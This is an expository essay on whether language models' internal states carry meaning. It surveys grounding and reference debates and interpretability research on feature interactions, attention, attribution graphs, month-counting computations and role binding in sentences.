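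Yetman's other disagreement with Harding matters more for understanding. Harding's tests are relative to a task, so they show at most that a state represents grammatical number for choosing verb forms. Yetman wants a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map helps with any journey through a city. If BERT's number state also led it to prefer "they" to "it" when referring back to the keys, that would be evidence that the state represents number more generally.

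### Words connected only to other words

A language model receives text, and grammatical number is a property of text. The model doesn't receive physical keys, so it might represent the word "keys" as plural and still have no state that is about the metal things that open cabinets.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this worry in 1990 with someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models are in this position. They conclude that the models cannot learn meaning because their training contains only the form of language, without its connection to the world. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, objects to what she calls the statistics-of-occurrence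 strategy, in which developers use data about which words and phrases occur together to train a network to behave much as a person might. According to Millière and Buckner, she argues that sensitivity to such statistics explains the models' behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does.

Recordings of the world would not by themselves connect a network's internal states to the things recorded. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings. The network would link the word "key" to the look and feel of keys, but it would be linking one kind of recorded data to another, just as a language model links words to words. Both need referential grounding, a relation that connects a state to the thing itself.

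Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can have internal states that mean something, and they appeal to information and selection. People write about keys partly because they have seen and used them, so text carries information about keys, just as books carry information about ancient cities to readers who have never been there. Selection is harder to establish, since predicting the next word seems to favour only states that help to predict words. In a recent summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main case on later training, which rewards chatbots for factual accuracy among other things. They argue that because the accuracy of an answer depends on the world, a state that survives because it helps to produce accurate answers has the function of tracking the world.

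This also answers part of Titus's objection. A model can be sensitive to word statistics and, through them, to what the words are about, much as a doctor can be sensitive to a tumour through its shadow on an X-ray. But I doubt the argument about later training is as secure as the one about verbs. The people who rate a chatbot's answers reward what they believe is true. When they are wrong, training favours the popular error, so a state's function might be to track what people accept rather than what is true. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the right thing to ask about but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have established it.

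### Borrowed reference and conceptual role

Another reply holds that a model needs no contact with things because its words already refer to them. Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can use a name to refer to a person while knowing almost nothing about them or having false beliefs about them. The name refers to that person because it reached the speaker through a chain of users that goes back to them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models, which learned their words from people who used those words to refer to things. If models belong to the same linguistic community as those people, "Paris" in a model's output could refer to Paris.

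Critics have focused on Kripke's requirement that each speaker intend to use the name as the previous one did, because it isn't clear that a language model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe several answers, including Jessica Pepp's view that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on. New names are also a puzzle. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, and no earlier speaker can have established what those names refer to.

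For evidence from inside models, though, I think the problem is that inherited reference could give a model's sentences meaning without giving any of its internal states content. If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, then a parrot that has learned to say "Paris" may also refer to Paris, but we could conclude nothing from that about what goes on inside the parrot.

Conceptual role semantics is more promising in that respect, because it holds that meaning comes from the relations among a system's own states. On this view, a concept is the concept of a key because of its place in a network of inferences, such as that keys open locks, that a lost key can be replaced, and that a locked door stays shut without a key. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is no object to point at. People's writing reflects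 how they connect such concepts, so a model could learn the connections from text.

But relations alone may not settle what a network is about. For example, east is opposite west, and someone who faces north and turns right faces east. If "east" and "west" swapped places throughout the network, and "left" and "right" did too, both statements would still hold. More text adds more constraints, such as that the sun rises in the east, but these involve other words whose meanings also need to be fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that at least part of the network must be connected to the world more directly. Ned Block's own version of the theory included links to perception and action, which a model that only reads and writes text lacks in any straightforward sense. It is also disputed whether a tendency for one state to follow another amounts to an inference, which can be right or wrong,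 or only to an association.

The case for meaning is strongest when the content is a property of text, such as grammatical number. When the content concerns things in the world, such as keys and diseases, the case depends on a contested theory of content, and further probing will not decide which theory is correct. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are entirely right, that would not show that models understand. They stress that they claim only that a model's states can be about the world.

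### From one feature to several

Representing a fact requires more than one meaningful state. Williams and colleagues list as an open question how models build representations of whole facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, out of representations of objects and properties. The same problem arises in the agreement example. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets" each mention a key and a cabinet, and each contain one singular and one plural noun. Suppose a model had four meaningful features, for key, cabinet, singular and plural, and recorded only which of them were present. It would be in the same state after both phrases, so it could not correctly produce "are" after the first and "is" after the second.

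## What is an interaction between features, and how is it measured?

A model choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" needs a state that depends on a combination of features, such as "plural" together with "subject of the sentence". The combined effect of features can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and statisticians call that difference an interaction.

### Splitting an output into parts

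Let A and B be two features, each either present or absent, and let f be a measurable quantity in the model, such as the logit for "are". Suppose f is 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when only A is, 1 when only B is, and 4 when both are. Each feature adds 1 on its own, so if their effects added up, f would be 2 when both are present.

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance") goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. It splits the output into four parts:

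f(A, B) = μ + g(A) + h(B) + k(A, B)

Here μ is the average output, g(A) is how far the average moves from μ when A has a given value, and h(B) is the same for B. The interaction, k(A, B), is whatever remains. If the four cases are equally common, μ is 1.5. The average is 2.5 when A is present and 0.5 when A is absent, so g(A) is +1 or −1, and h(B) takes the same values.

| A | B | Output | Mean | Effect of A | Effect of B | Interaction |
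|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| present | absent | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| absent | present | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| present | present | 4 | 1.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

If the last output were 2 instead of 4, the mean would be 1, each feature's effect would be ±0.5, and the interaction would be zero in every row. With more features, the formula has one term for every subset of them, as *GRANITE* (2026) sets out for features that vary independently. For three features, the terms are the mean, three single-feature terms, three pair terms and one three-way term.

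The size of an interaction depends on how often each case occurs. If A and B are each present only 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, the model still produces 0, 1, 1 and 4, but the mean is now 0.22 and the interaction when both features are present is 1.62 instead of 0.5. If A and B were correlated so strongly that they always appeared together, a researcher would see only the outputs 0 and 4, and no amount of data would show how much of the 4 was due to each feature and how much to the pair. *SAILS* (2026) gives the conditions that make the split unique. When the features are independent, each term has to average to zero over every feature it contains. When they are correlated, the averages need weights, such as the probability of each combination. Words in ordinary text are heavily correlated ("Golden" often comes before "Gate"), so a researcher who wants to separate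 the features' individual effects from their interaction has to write prompts in which the features vary independently.

Whether two features interact also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose the probability of an answer is 10 per cent with neither feature, 20 per cent with either one and 40 per cent with both. The features interact in their effect on the probability, because adding their separate gains would give only 30 per cent, but not in their effect on its logarithm, because each feature doubles the probability whether or not the other is present. A claim that two features interact should therefore specify the quantity they affect and the set of inputs.

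*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) used log-probabilities to test whether a model keeps its facts in one store that serves every task. If it did, the log-probability of a correct answer should be the sum of a term for how well known the fact is and a term for how easy the task is. The data contradicted this at every stage of training the study examined, so how well the model recalled one fact relative to another depended on the task. This counts against the view that a model simply has a stored fact, whatever task it needs the fact for. Interactions can also be small. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the internal state was close to the sum of one vector for the task and one for the current token.

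### Where a transformer combines features

The residual stream is a running sum, so two features that different layers write into it don't interact there. Interactions come from steps that do more than add. The simplest example is a neuron in an MLP layer. Let a be 1 when feature A is present and 0 when it is absent, and define b the same way for feature B. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If a later layer receives a + b directly, plus twice the neuron's output, its input is 0 when neither feature is present, 1 when only one is, and 4 when both are, as in the table.

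A single neuron can pick out only some sets of input combinations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that should respond to pairs of numbers that sum to 5 and to no others. Before the threshold is applied, the neuron's input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore add up to the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4, because both totals contain the same four amounts. If the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 are both positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well, and the neuron also responds to a pair that sums to 4 or 6. So a network needs some intermediate step between reading two numbers and representing their sum.

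Attention combines features by multiplying them, because a head's score for a token t and an earlier token s is the dot product of t's query and s's key. Let x and y be the residual streams at t and s, each written as a sparse autoencoder's sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ. Multiplying out the dot product then gives

score(t, s) ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(x) fⱼ(y) Mᵢⱼ, with Mᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀ Qᵀ K dⱼ,

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. (The formula leaves out a constant scaling factor, bias terms and the autoencoder's error.) Mathematicians call such an expression bilinear, because it is linear in x when y stays fixed and linear in y when x does. For a given head, Mᵢⱼ is a fixed number for each pair of features. If it is 0.5 and the two strengths are 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score, and if either feature is absent, it adds nothing. Softmax then brings in another dependence,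 because tokens compete for a total weight of one.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used this sum to turn the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, into readable rules. One illustrative rule raises the probability of "English" when the name of a Canadian city comes somewhere before "speaks", and another lowers it when the city is Montreal. About 100 rules of the first type described most of the features they examined fairly well. Rules of the second type occurred in over a quarter of features as early as the first layer. They are easy to miss for anyone who reads only the texts on which a feature is most active, because they keep the feature inactive. Rules for later layers were less accurate and needed more pairs.

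A feature may also matter only because it directs attention. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply each feature's direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer to see how the feature changes what its own token attends to and how much attention that token gets from later ones. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models they studied, features took part in attention most in the middle layers. A feature that directs attention could have a precise function without corresponding to any recognisable word, so labels taken from texts would not describe that function.

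The number of feature pairs is a practical obstacle. A dictionary the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet has over 10¹⁵ pairs for each attention head. Only a few hundred features are active on any one token, so the sum is manageable for a single prompt, but it still has tens of thousands of terms for each pair of tokens.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features but doesn't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's, because an MLP full of hard-to-interpret neurons lies between them. Researchers address this with a transcoder, a second network trained to approximate the MLP layer's output from the same input, using a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a cross-layer version in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP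 outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold.

They then choose a prompt and draw an attribution graph for it. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens, along with error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Each edge gives the contribution of one node to a later one. To make these contributions well defined, the researchers freeze two things at the values they had on that prompt: the attention weights of every head, and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps. Once these are constants, everything between one feature and the next is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

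edge(s → t) = (strength of s) × w(s → t),

where w adds up all the fixed routes from s to t. The target's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges, so doubling the strength of a source doubles its contribution.

For example, an 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues found paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's initial, and from there to features that promote the whole acronym. When they reversed the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features in the original model, the features that promote an acronym starting with "DA" weakened.

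Researchers often say that two features interact when one contributes to the other. The graph shows this contribution as an edge, but it is not an interaction in the ANOVA sense, because the contributions to a node add up. Joint effects arise at the thresholds. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the "DA" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.7 from "Digital" and 0.6 from "Analytics". Either contribution alone would leave the feature at zero, but the graph shows two separate edges of 0.7 and 0.6. A researcher has to remove one input and observe the effect to find out that the feature requires both.

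Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, show that a similar linear graph can be built without a transcoder by freezing the attention weights and the strength with which each MLP neuron was active. Their results also suggest that a large edge on one prompt may belong to something the model does on every prompt. GPT-2 small completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", and earlier intervention experiments had established which heads cause this. The method also attributed large contributions to components in the first layer, but these were nearly as large on matched prompts that removed the task, whereas the components known to matter in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on those prompts.

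Freezing attention leaves out more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that graphs of this type include the value and output matrices but not the query and key matrices. The graph can therefore show what a head carried from one token to another, but not why it attended to that token. In some cases this omits the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, reads a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and then completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph correctly had an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but this explains almost nothing, because the interesting step in an induction circuit is the choice of that token over all the others. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but did not show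 how the model had settled on 1945.

### Explaining where a head attends

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain where heads attend by breaking the attention score into a sum over pairs of query and key features. For each edge between tokens, they record how much each head contributed, and for the important heads they list the feature pairs that added most to the score. In the Aunt Sally case, an early group of heads copied information about "Aunt" onto the name that followed it, which activated a feature for names of aunts and uncles. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because of that feature. When the researchers removed the feature from those heads' keys, the model predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

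For "Aunt Mary Sue", the list contained two separate pairings. A feature for "Mary" paired with a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for aunts' names paired with its counterpart on the other token. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunts' names, contributed little. A map of where the head attends could not have shown these separate pairings, because it reflects only the total score across all pairs.

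In the most telling case from Kamath and colleagues, Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. The difference came mainly from two groups of attention heads. The pair yellow and banana raised the attention scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, while red and banana did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The answer depends on the colour and the fruit together, so this interaction carries information about bananas. The heads seemed to check directly whether the two go together. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with the colour in the question. The same heads played a similar part when the prompt asked whether 18+5=23.

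The method does not automatically explain why a head did not attend to the other tokens, which can matter as much as the score of the token it did attend to. It also lacks linear edges through MLP layers, because Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with autoencoders on the residual stream to keep track of the heads.

Work published since then tries to make attention easier to take apart. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no dictionary of features. They gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of fruits, animals, vehicles and other items, followed by a request for one category, and picked out heads that attended to the matching items. For each category they averaged the products of query and key vectors over tokens that matched, and subtracted the same average over tokens that didn't:

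ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match].

The remainder is the part of the query-key space where the category makes a difference, and for each of the five main categories it was a single direction. Swapping the keys' components along these five directions moved far more attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, than swapping them along five random directions. Some of the attention did not move, so it also depended on something else. The researcher has to decide in advance which feature to look for, and Lee and colleagues point out that a category that makes sense to people may not be the unit the model uses.

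*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also looks for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token, and finds them in only one run of the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model instead. They trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo further, penalising every attention link between tokens, until the two models used only 0.22 and 0.44 per cent of the possible links. Prediction quality hardly fell, and the circuits for the tasks they tested needed up to four times fewer heads. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same answers in a more complicated way.

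### Counting months

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied the ANOVA formula to whole activations instead of single numbers. In one of their prompts, a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and the model has to complete a statement that this is the same time as between May 13 and some other date. The answer is July. If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, numbered around the year, the answer is

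D = C + (B − A).

The prompt never mentions the difference B − A, which is two months here, so the model has to derive it.

They ran all 1,728 combinations of three months, each in ten versions with different names, dates and words for "conference". Most of their results come from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. When the three months were all different, the model's top prediction was correct 62 per cent of the time. The correct month was among its top three predictions 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

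No sum of separate effects could solve this task reliably. Suppose the score for each possible answer were the sum of three amounts, one depending only on A, one only on B, and one only on C. When any one of A, B, and C is fixed and the other two vary, each of the twelve months is the correct answer equally often. Averaged over all the questions, the correct month would therefore get exactly the same score as the month after it. The model's accuracy thus implies that some interaction exists, but what form it takes inside the model is an open question.

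After each layer, Arora and colleagues split the activation at the last token into eight vectors: a mean, one term each for A, B and C alone, the pair terms AB, BC and CA, and the three-way term ABC. To get the AB term, they average the activation over every C for a given A and B, then subtract the mean and the separate terms for A and B. Any component of the activation that depends only on B − A must be in the AB term. It can't be in the term for A alone because, for a fixed A, the difference takes all twelve values equally often, so averaging over B removes it.

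To measure how far the AB term follows the difference, they averaged its vectors over all pairs of months with the same gap (January and March, February and April, and so on). They then compared the squared lengths:

order = E‖average AB vector for each gap‖² / E‖AB vector‖²

This ratio is 1 if the AB term depends only on the gap and would be about 0.09 for random vectors. This calculation excludes prompts with repeated months because they produce unusually long vectors that would inflate the result.

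In the middle layers, the AB term mostly followed B − A. The ABC term had little structure until layers 17 and 18, where it abruptly began to follow the answer D. The AB term's share of the activation's variation peaked at layer 15 and started to fall around layers 17 and 18, while the ABC term's share rose steeply. The model seems to first represent the gap B − A and then combine it with the third month to get the answer.

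Interventions on the last token's activation support that reading. Subtracting the AB term hurt accuracy most at layers 15 to 17, and subtracting the ABC term hurt it most from layer 18 on. Replacing the whole activation with the mean plus the AB term preserved accuracy until about layer 17, and after that the mean plus the ABC term preserved it. The model did better with only the mean and the ABC term than with its full activation, perhaps because some of the other terms interfere with the last steps. When the researchers removed the AB term at layer 15 and let the model continue, the ABC term failed to take on its usual size and order at layer 18, so the later state depends on the earlier one.

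Arora and colleagues used steering to test whether the model uses the order in these terms, since a term could be necessary even if its arrangement didn't matter. They replaced the average AB vector for one gap with the average vector for a gap four months longer, which should turn July into November in the example. These changes shifted the model towards the predicted months, most effectively in layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 onwards, the corresponding change to the answer vector worked instead. They used vectors at their natural size, so the objection about unnatural strengths in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment applies less here.

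The researchers also wrote similar prompts about hours on a clock and replaced the AB vector for a given pair of months with the vector for the corresponding hours. This restored much of the accuracy lost by removing the AB term. The vector for "two later" therefore seems to be partly independent of what the model is counting, which is hard to explain if the model only recalls facts about months. Transferring vectors from months to hours made the model less accurate than normal. The ABC terms transferred poorly between many pairs of tasks until the researchers rotated one task's vectors to line up with the other's.

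The same change from a pair term to a three-way term appeared in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and also with weekdays and musical notes. In the Gemma models, the change was spread over several layers.

### An orderly interaction the model ignores

The BC and CA terms show why the interventions were necessary. The task doesn't require the difference between March and May, or between May and January. Removing either term had little effect on accuracy in any layer, and keeping only the mean and one of these terms left the model much less accurate from about layer 15. A researcher who looked only at the geometry might still have called both terms part of the calculation, because the BC term clearly followed C − B and the CA term clearly followed A − C.

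Control prompts suggest where this unused order comes from. In one, three months appear but the model only has to name the month after the third. In another, the months are the dates of three talks and the model has to repeat the second date. The pair terms in these prompts were small but could still closely follow the differences between the months. The three-way term had almost no order. Months apparently produce ordered pair terms just by appearing together, so order in the pair terms is weak evidence that a model is calculating anything.

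The order of other interactions does not correspond to anything in the task. For example, interference from superposition can activate a feature that is absent from the input only when two other features occur together. Large models may have a lot of this interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that features which never occur together can have large weights between them that do not affect the model's behaviour on real text.

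Even an interaction between features with related meanings may have no effect. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures interactions in a relative of the sparse autoencoder and sorts 1,536 features into 73 groups by how strongly they interact. GPT-4o read descriptions of a few features from a group and had to pick another member from five candidates. It was right 66 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. So features that interact strongly tend to have related meanings, but the BC and CA terms would have passed a similar test.

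An interaction is evidence about understanding only if it corresponds to something in the subject matter and the model uses that correspondence to produce its answer. For questions about months, the AB term meets both conditions. It counts against the hypothesis that each word in the prompt separately raises the probability of certain answers, and the transfer from hours makes it unlikely that the model relies on memorised questions. It is much weaker evidence against a patchwork of heuristics, because the model could work out the gap with a rule that works for some pairs of months and fails for others. The model's first choice was wrong more than a third of the time, which fits a patchwork at least as well as a general rule. Arora and colleagues mention that other researchers have traced arithmetic on cyclic concepts to individual neurons at layer 18 of the same model, and evidence at that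 level could help show whether the model uses a patchwork or a general rule.

The experiment is also easier to analyze than most of what language models do. The researchers chose and varied the words A, B and C, so they did not have to discover the features first. All three words came from the same cycle, and the question had one correct answer. The number of prompts grows exponentially with the number of variables, so adding a fourth month would raise it from 1,728 to 20,736.

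## Does a model keep track of who did what to whom?

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, it would represent both sentences identically, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that the same problem arises in arithmetic and logic, where 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4 and "If P, then Q" differs from "If Q, then P". A system that handles such cases has to encode which item fills which role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and usually ask how the brain solves it.

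A model could track roles with a separate feature for each combination of noun and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". For 10,000 nouns and two roles, it would need 20,000 features, and another 10,000 for each additional role. These features would also have nothing in common, so what the model learned about cats as subjects wouldn't help it with cats as objects.

### Swapping the names

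Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", without having to learn the two sentences separately. Millière and Buckner use this example to illustrate systematicity, the way that linguistic abilities come in related groups. The usual explanation for systematicity is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and on how grammar combines them.

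A tourist who has memorised the foreign phrase for "Jerry loves Paul" as a string of sounds may not know how to say that Paul loves Jerry. If so, we would conclude that the tourist does not understand the phrase. Block's lookup machine has the same weakness, since deleting every stored conversation about Paul loving Jerry would leave the rest intact. Systematicity counts as a mark of understanding because it distinguishes grasping the parts of a sentence from memorising the whole.

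In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to pose a dilemma for neural networks. Conventional programs work on discrete symbols in explicit structures, so the same procedure applies whichever name comes first. Neural networks have only patterns of activation and connection weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to be systematic or succeed only by implementing a symbol system, in which case they are no alternative to one. Systematic behaviour would answer only the first half of this dilemma, so researchers also have to find out how the network encodes structure.

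### Multiplying words by roles

In 1990, Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, proposed a way to put symbolic structure into vectors. His tensor product representations give each item, or filler, a vector and each role another. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. Adding up the results for all the filler-role pairs gives the representation of the whole structure.

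Suppose "cats" is represented by the vector (1, 2), "dogs" by (3, 1), the subject role by (1, 1) and the object role by (1, −1). These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the verb to keep it small.

| Sentence | Sum of the nouns | Subject noun × subject role | Object noun × object role | Sum of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
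| dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sentences have the same sum of nouns but different sums of products. We can also recover each noun from the sum of products, which is called unbinding. To find the subject of the first sentence, we split its code into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1) and take the dot product of each pair with the subject role (1, 1). This gives 2 and 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1, 2), which is "cats". The same steps with the object role give 6 and 2, and then (3, 1), which is "dogs". The role vectors here are at right angles, but exact unbinding is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

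The products are an interaction in the ANOVA sense. Replacing "cats" with "dogs" changes the code by a different vector depending on whether the noun is the subject or the object, so no sum of a word effect and a role effect could produce these codes.

McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general formula,

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. W can mix all the numbers together, so a state could have this structure even if none of its individual numbers meant anything to a human reader. No one builds the formula into a language model. The question is whether training produces states that fit it anyway.

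### Replacing a model's states with a formula

McCoy and colleagues developed their DISCOVER test on small networks. One type of network learned to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its first half compressed the list into a single vector, and its second half produced the reversed list from that vector. The researchers chose a set of roles, such as a letter's position in the list, and adjusted the formula's vectors until its results were as close as possible to the vectors the first half produced. Then they gave the second half the formula's result in place of the first half's vector.

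When the roles combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the network still reversed at least 99.98 per cent of lists correctly in all ten training runs. The formula did poorly when the roles used only positions from the left or were the same for every letter, so its successes are informative. Extra parameters don't explain these successes, because a scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours worked less well despite having 729 roles, compared with 21 for positions from both ends.

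The researchers next studied seven language models with openly available weights, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They guessed that the state at the full stop would summarise the preceding sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that state. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect at every layer they tried, and it remained perfect when they substituted a formula with the roles subject, verb and object. For sentences with more varied grammar, word positions counted from both ends worked much better than grammatical roles. The state at the full stop seems to record mainly word order.

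A newly trained network read the states in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure. To test whether a model does, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, six tasks from arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. For every part of the input that varied from prompt to prompt, they replaced the model's states with ones computed from the formula, at all 25 layers they counted, and had the model answer from the replacements. In the best version of the formula, each token's state encoded that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list assigned to x". With that version, the model's average accuracy on every task was within 2.4 percentage points of its accuracy with the original states.

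The researchers wrote the rules that assigned these roles, so the formula started from a correct analysis of each prompt. The experiment shows that the rest of GPT-OSS's computation can run on states organised in this way, but not how the model works out that "polite" modifies the object. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must capture whatever information the model relies on, but may also contain structure the model lacks.

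### Moving an adjective

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can subtract one word–role pair from a state and add another. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the code for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the code for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS, whose task was to put the sentence into the present tense, then gave the present-tense version of "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89 per cent of the time and moving a relative clause 96 per cent, although the latter also required one verb in the output to change from singular to plural. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 98 per cent of the time. Across 31 types of edit, the mean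 accuracy was 90.3 per cent.

These interventions are stronger evidence than the replacements because they test whether one part of a state does what its label implies. Replacing a whole state shows only that the new state is sufficient to produce the behavior. The relative-clause edits are especially informative because the model had to apply number agreement to a structure that was not in its prompt.

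The edits also showed where GPT-OSS keeps this information. Editing the states at a word's own token was nearly enough to change the word. To change a word's role, the researchers had to edit the states of many tokens, and performance dropped substantially when they edited only the word that moved. So a token's state largely determines which word the model treats as being there, while the structure of the sentence is spread over many tokens. In a further experiment on two of the grammar tasks, edits that followed the structure of the sentence were accurate, while edits that followed only word order were not. This contrasts with the result for the states at full stops.

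GPT-OSS could still have had a separate code for every word–role pair, because the formula is flexible enough to memorise such codes. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted it again without certain pairs. For example, the sentences for fitting might include "scientist" but never as the subject. The formula then had to predict the model's states for sentences with "scientist" as subject. If the codes had no common pattern, no method could do better on n unfamiliar pairs than assigning the remaining words to the remaining roles at random, which is right once in n! attempts (one in six for three pairs). The formula clearly beat this on five of the six tasks. Arithmetic was the exception, so GPT-OSS might encode "3 as the second number" in a way that has little to do with "3 as the first number".

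### Alice in France, Bob in Thailand

Besides grammatical roles, a model has to keep track of other relations, such as who lives where when a text mentions two people and two countries. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds one label vector to the states for Alice and France and another to the states for Bob and Thailand, and answers the question by finding the country whose label matches the person's.

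A label is hard to isolate, but researchers can estimate the difference between two labels by averaging over many prompts. In LLaMA 30B, Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which swapped the countries' labels. The share of answers that matched the text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they swapped the labels of both the people and the countries, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors had almost no effect. Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model from two families, but a model solved one question-answering task in another way.

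Adding these labels works because each person and country has its own token and therefore its own residual stream, which keeps "France plus label 1" separate from "Thailand plus label 2". The argument that adding vectors cannot solve the binding problem applies when one vector has to hold several pairs, as at the end of a sentence. A model needs products there because if it added the states of all four tokens into a single vector, the sum would not show which label belonged to which country.

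Two pairs are also much easier to keep apart than twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used longer lists to find out what information a model uses to retrieve an item. One prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" A second might be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the model's internal state at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If this state pointed to a position in the list, the model should now answer "jam", because Ann is second in the second prompt and jam is second in the first. If it contained the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it pointed directly to the second prompt's answer, the model should say "pie".

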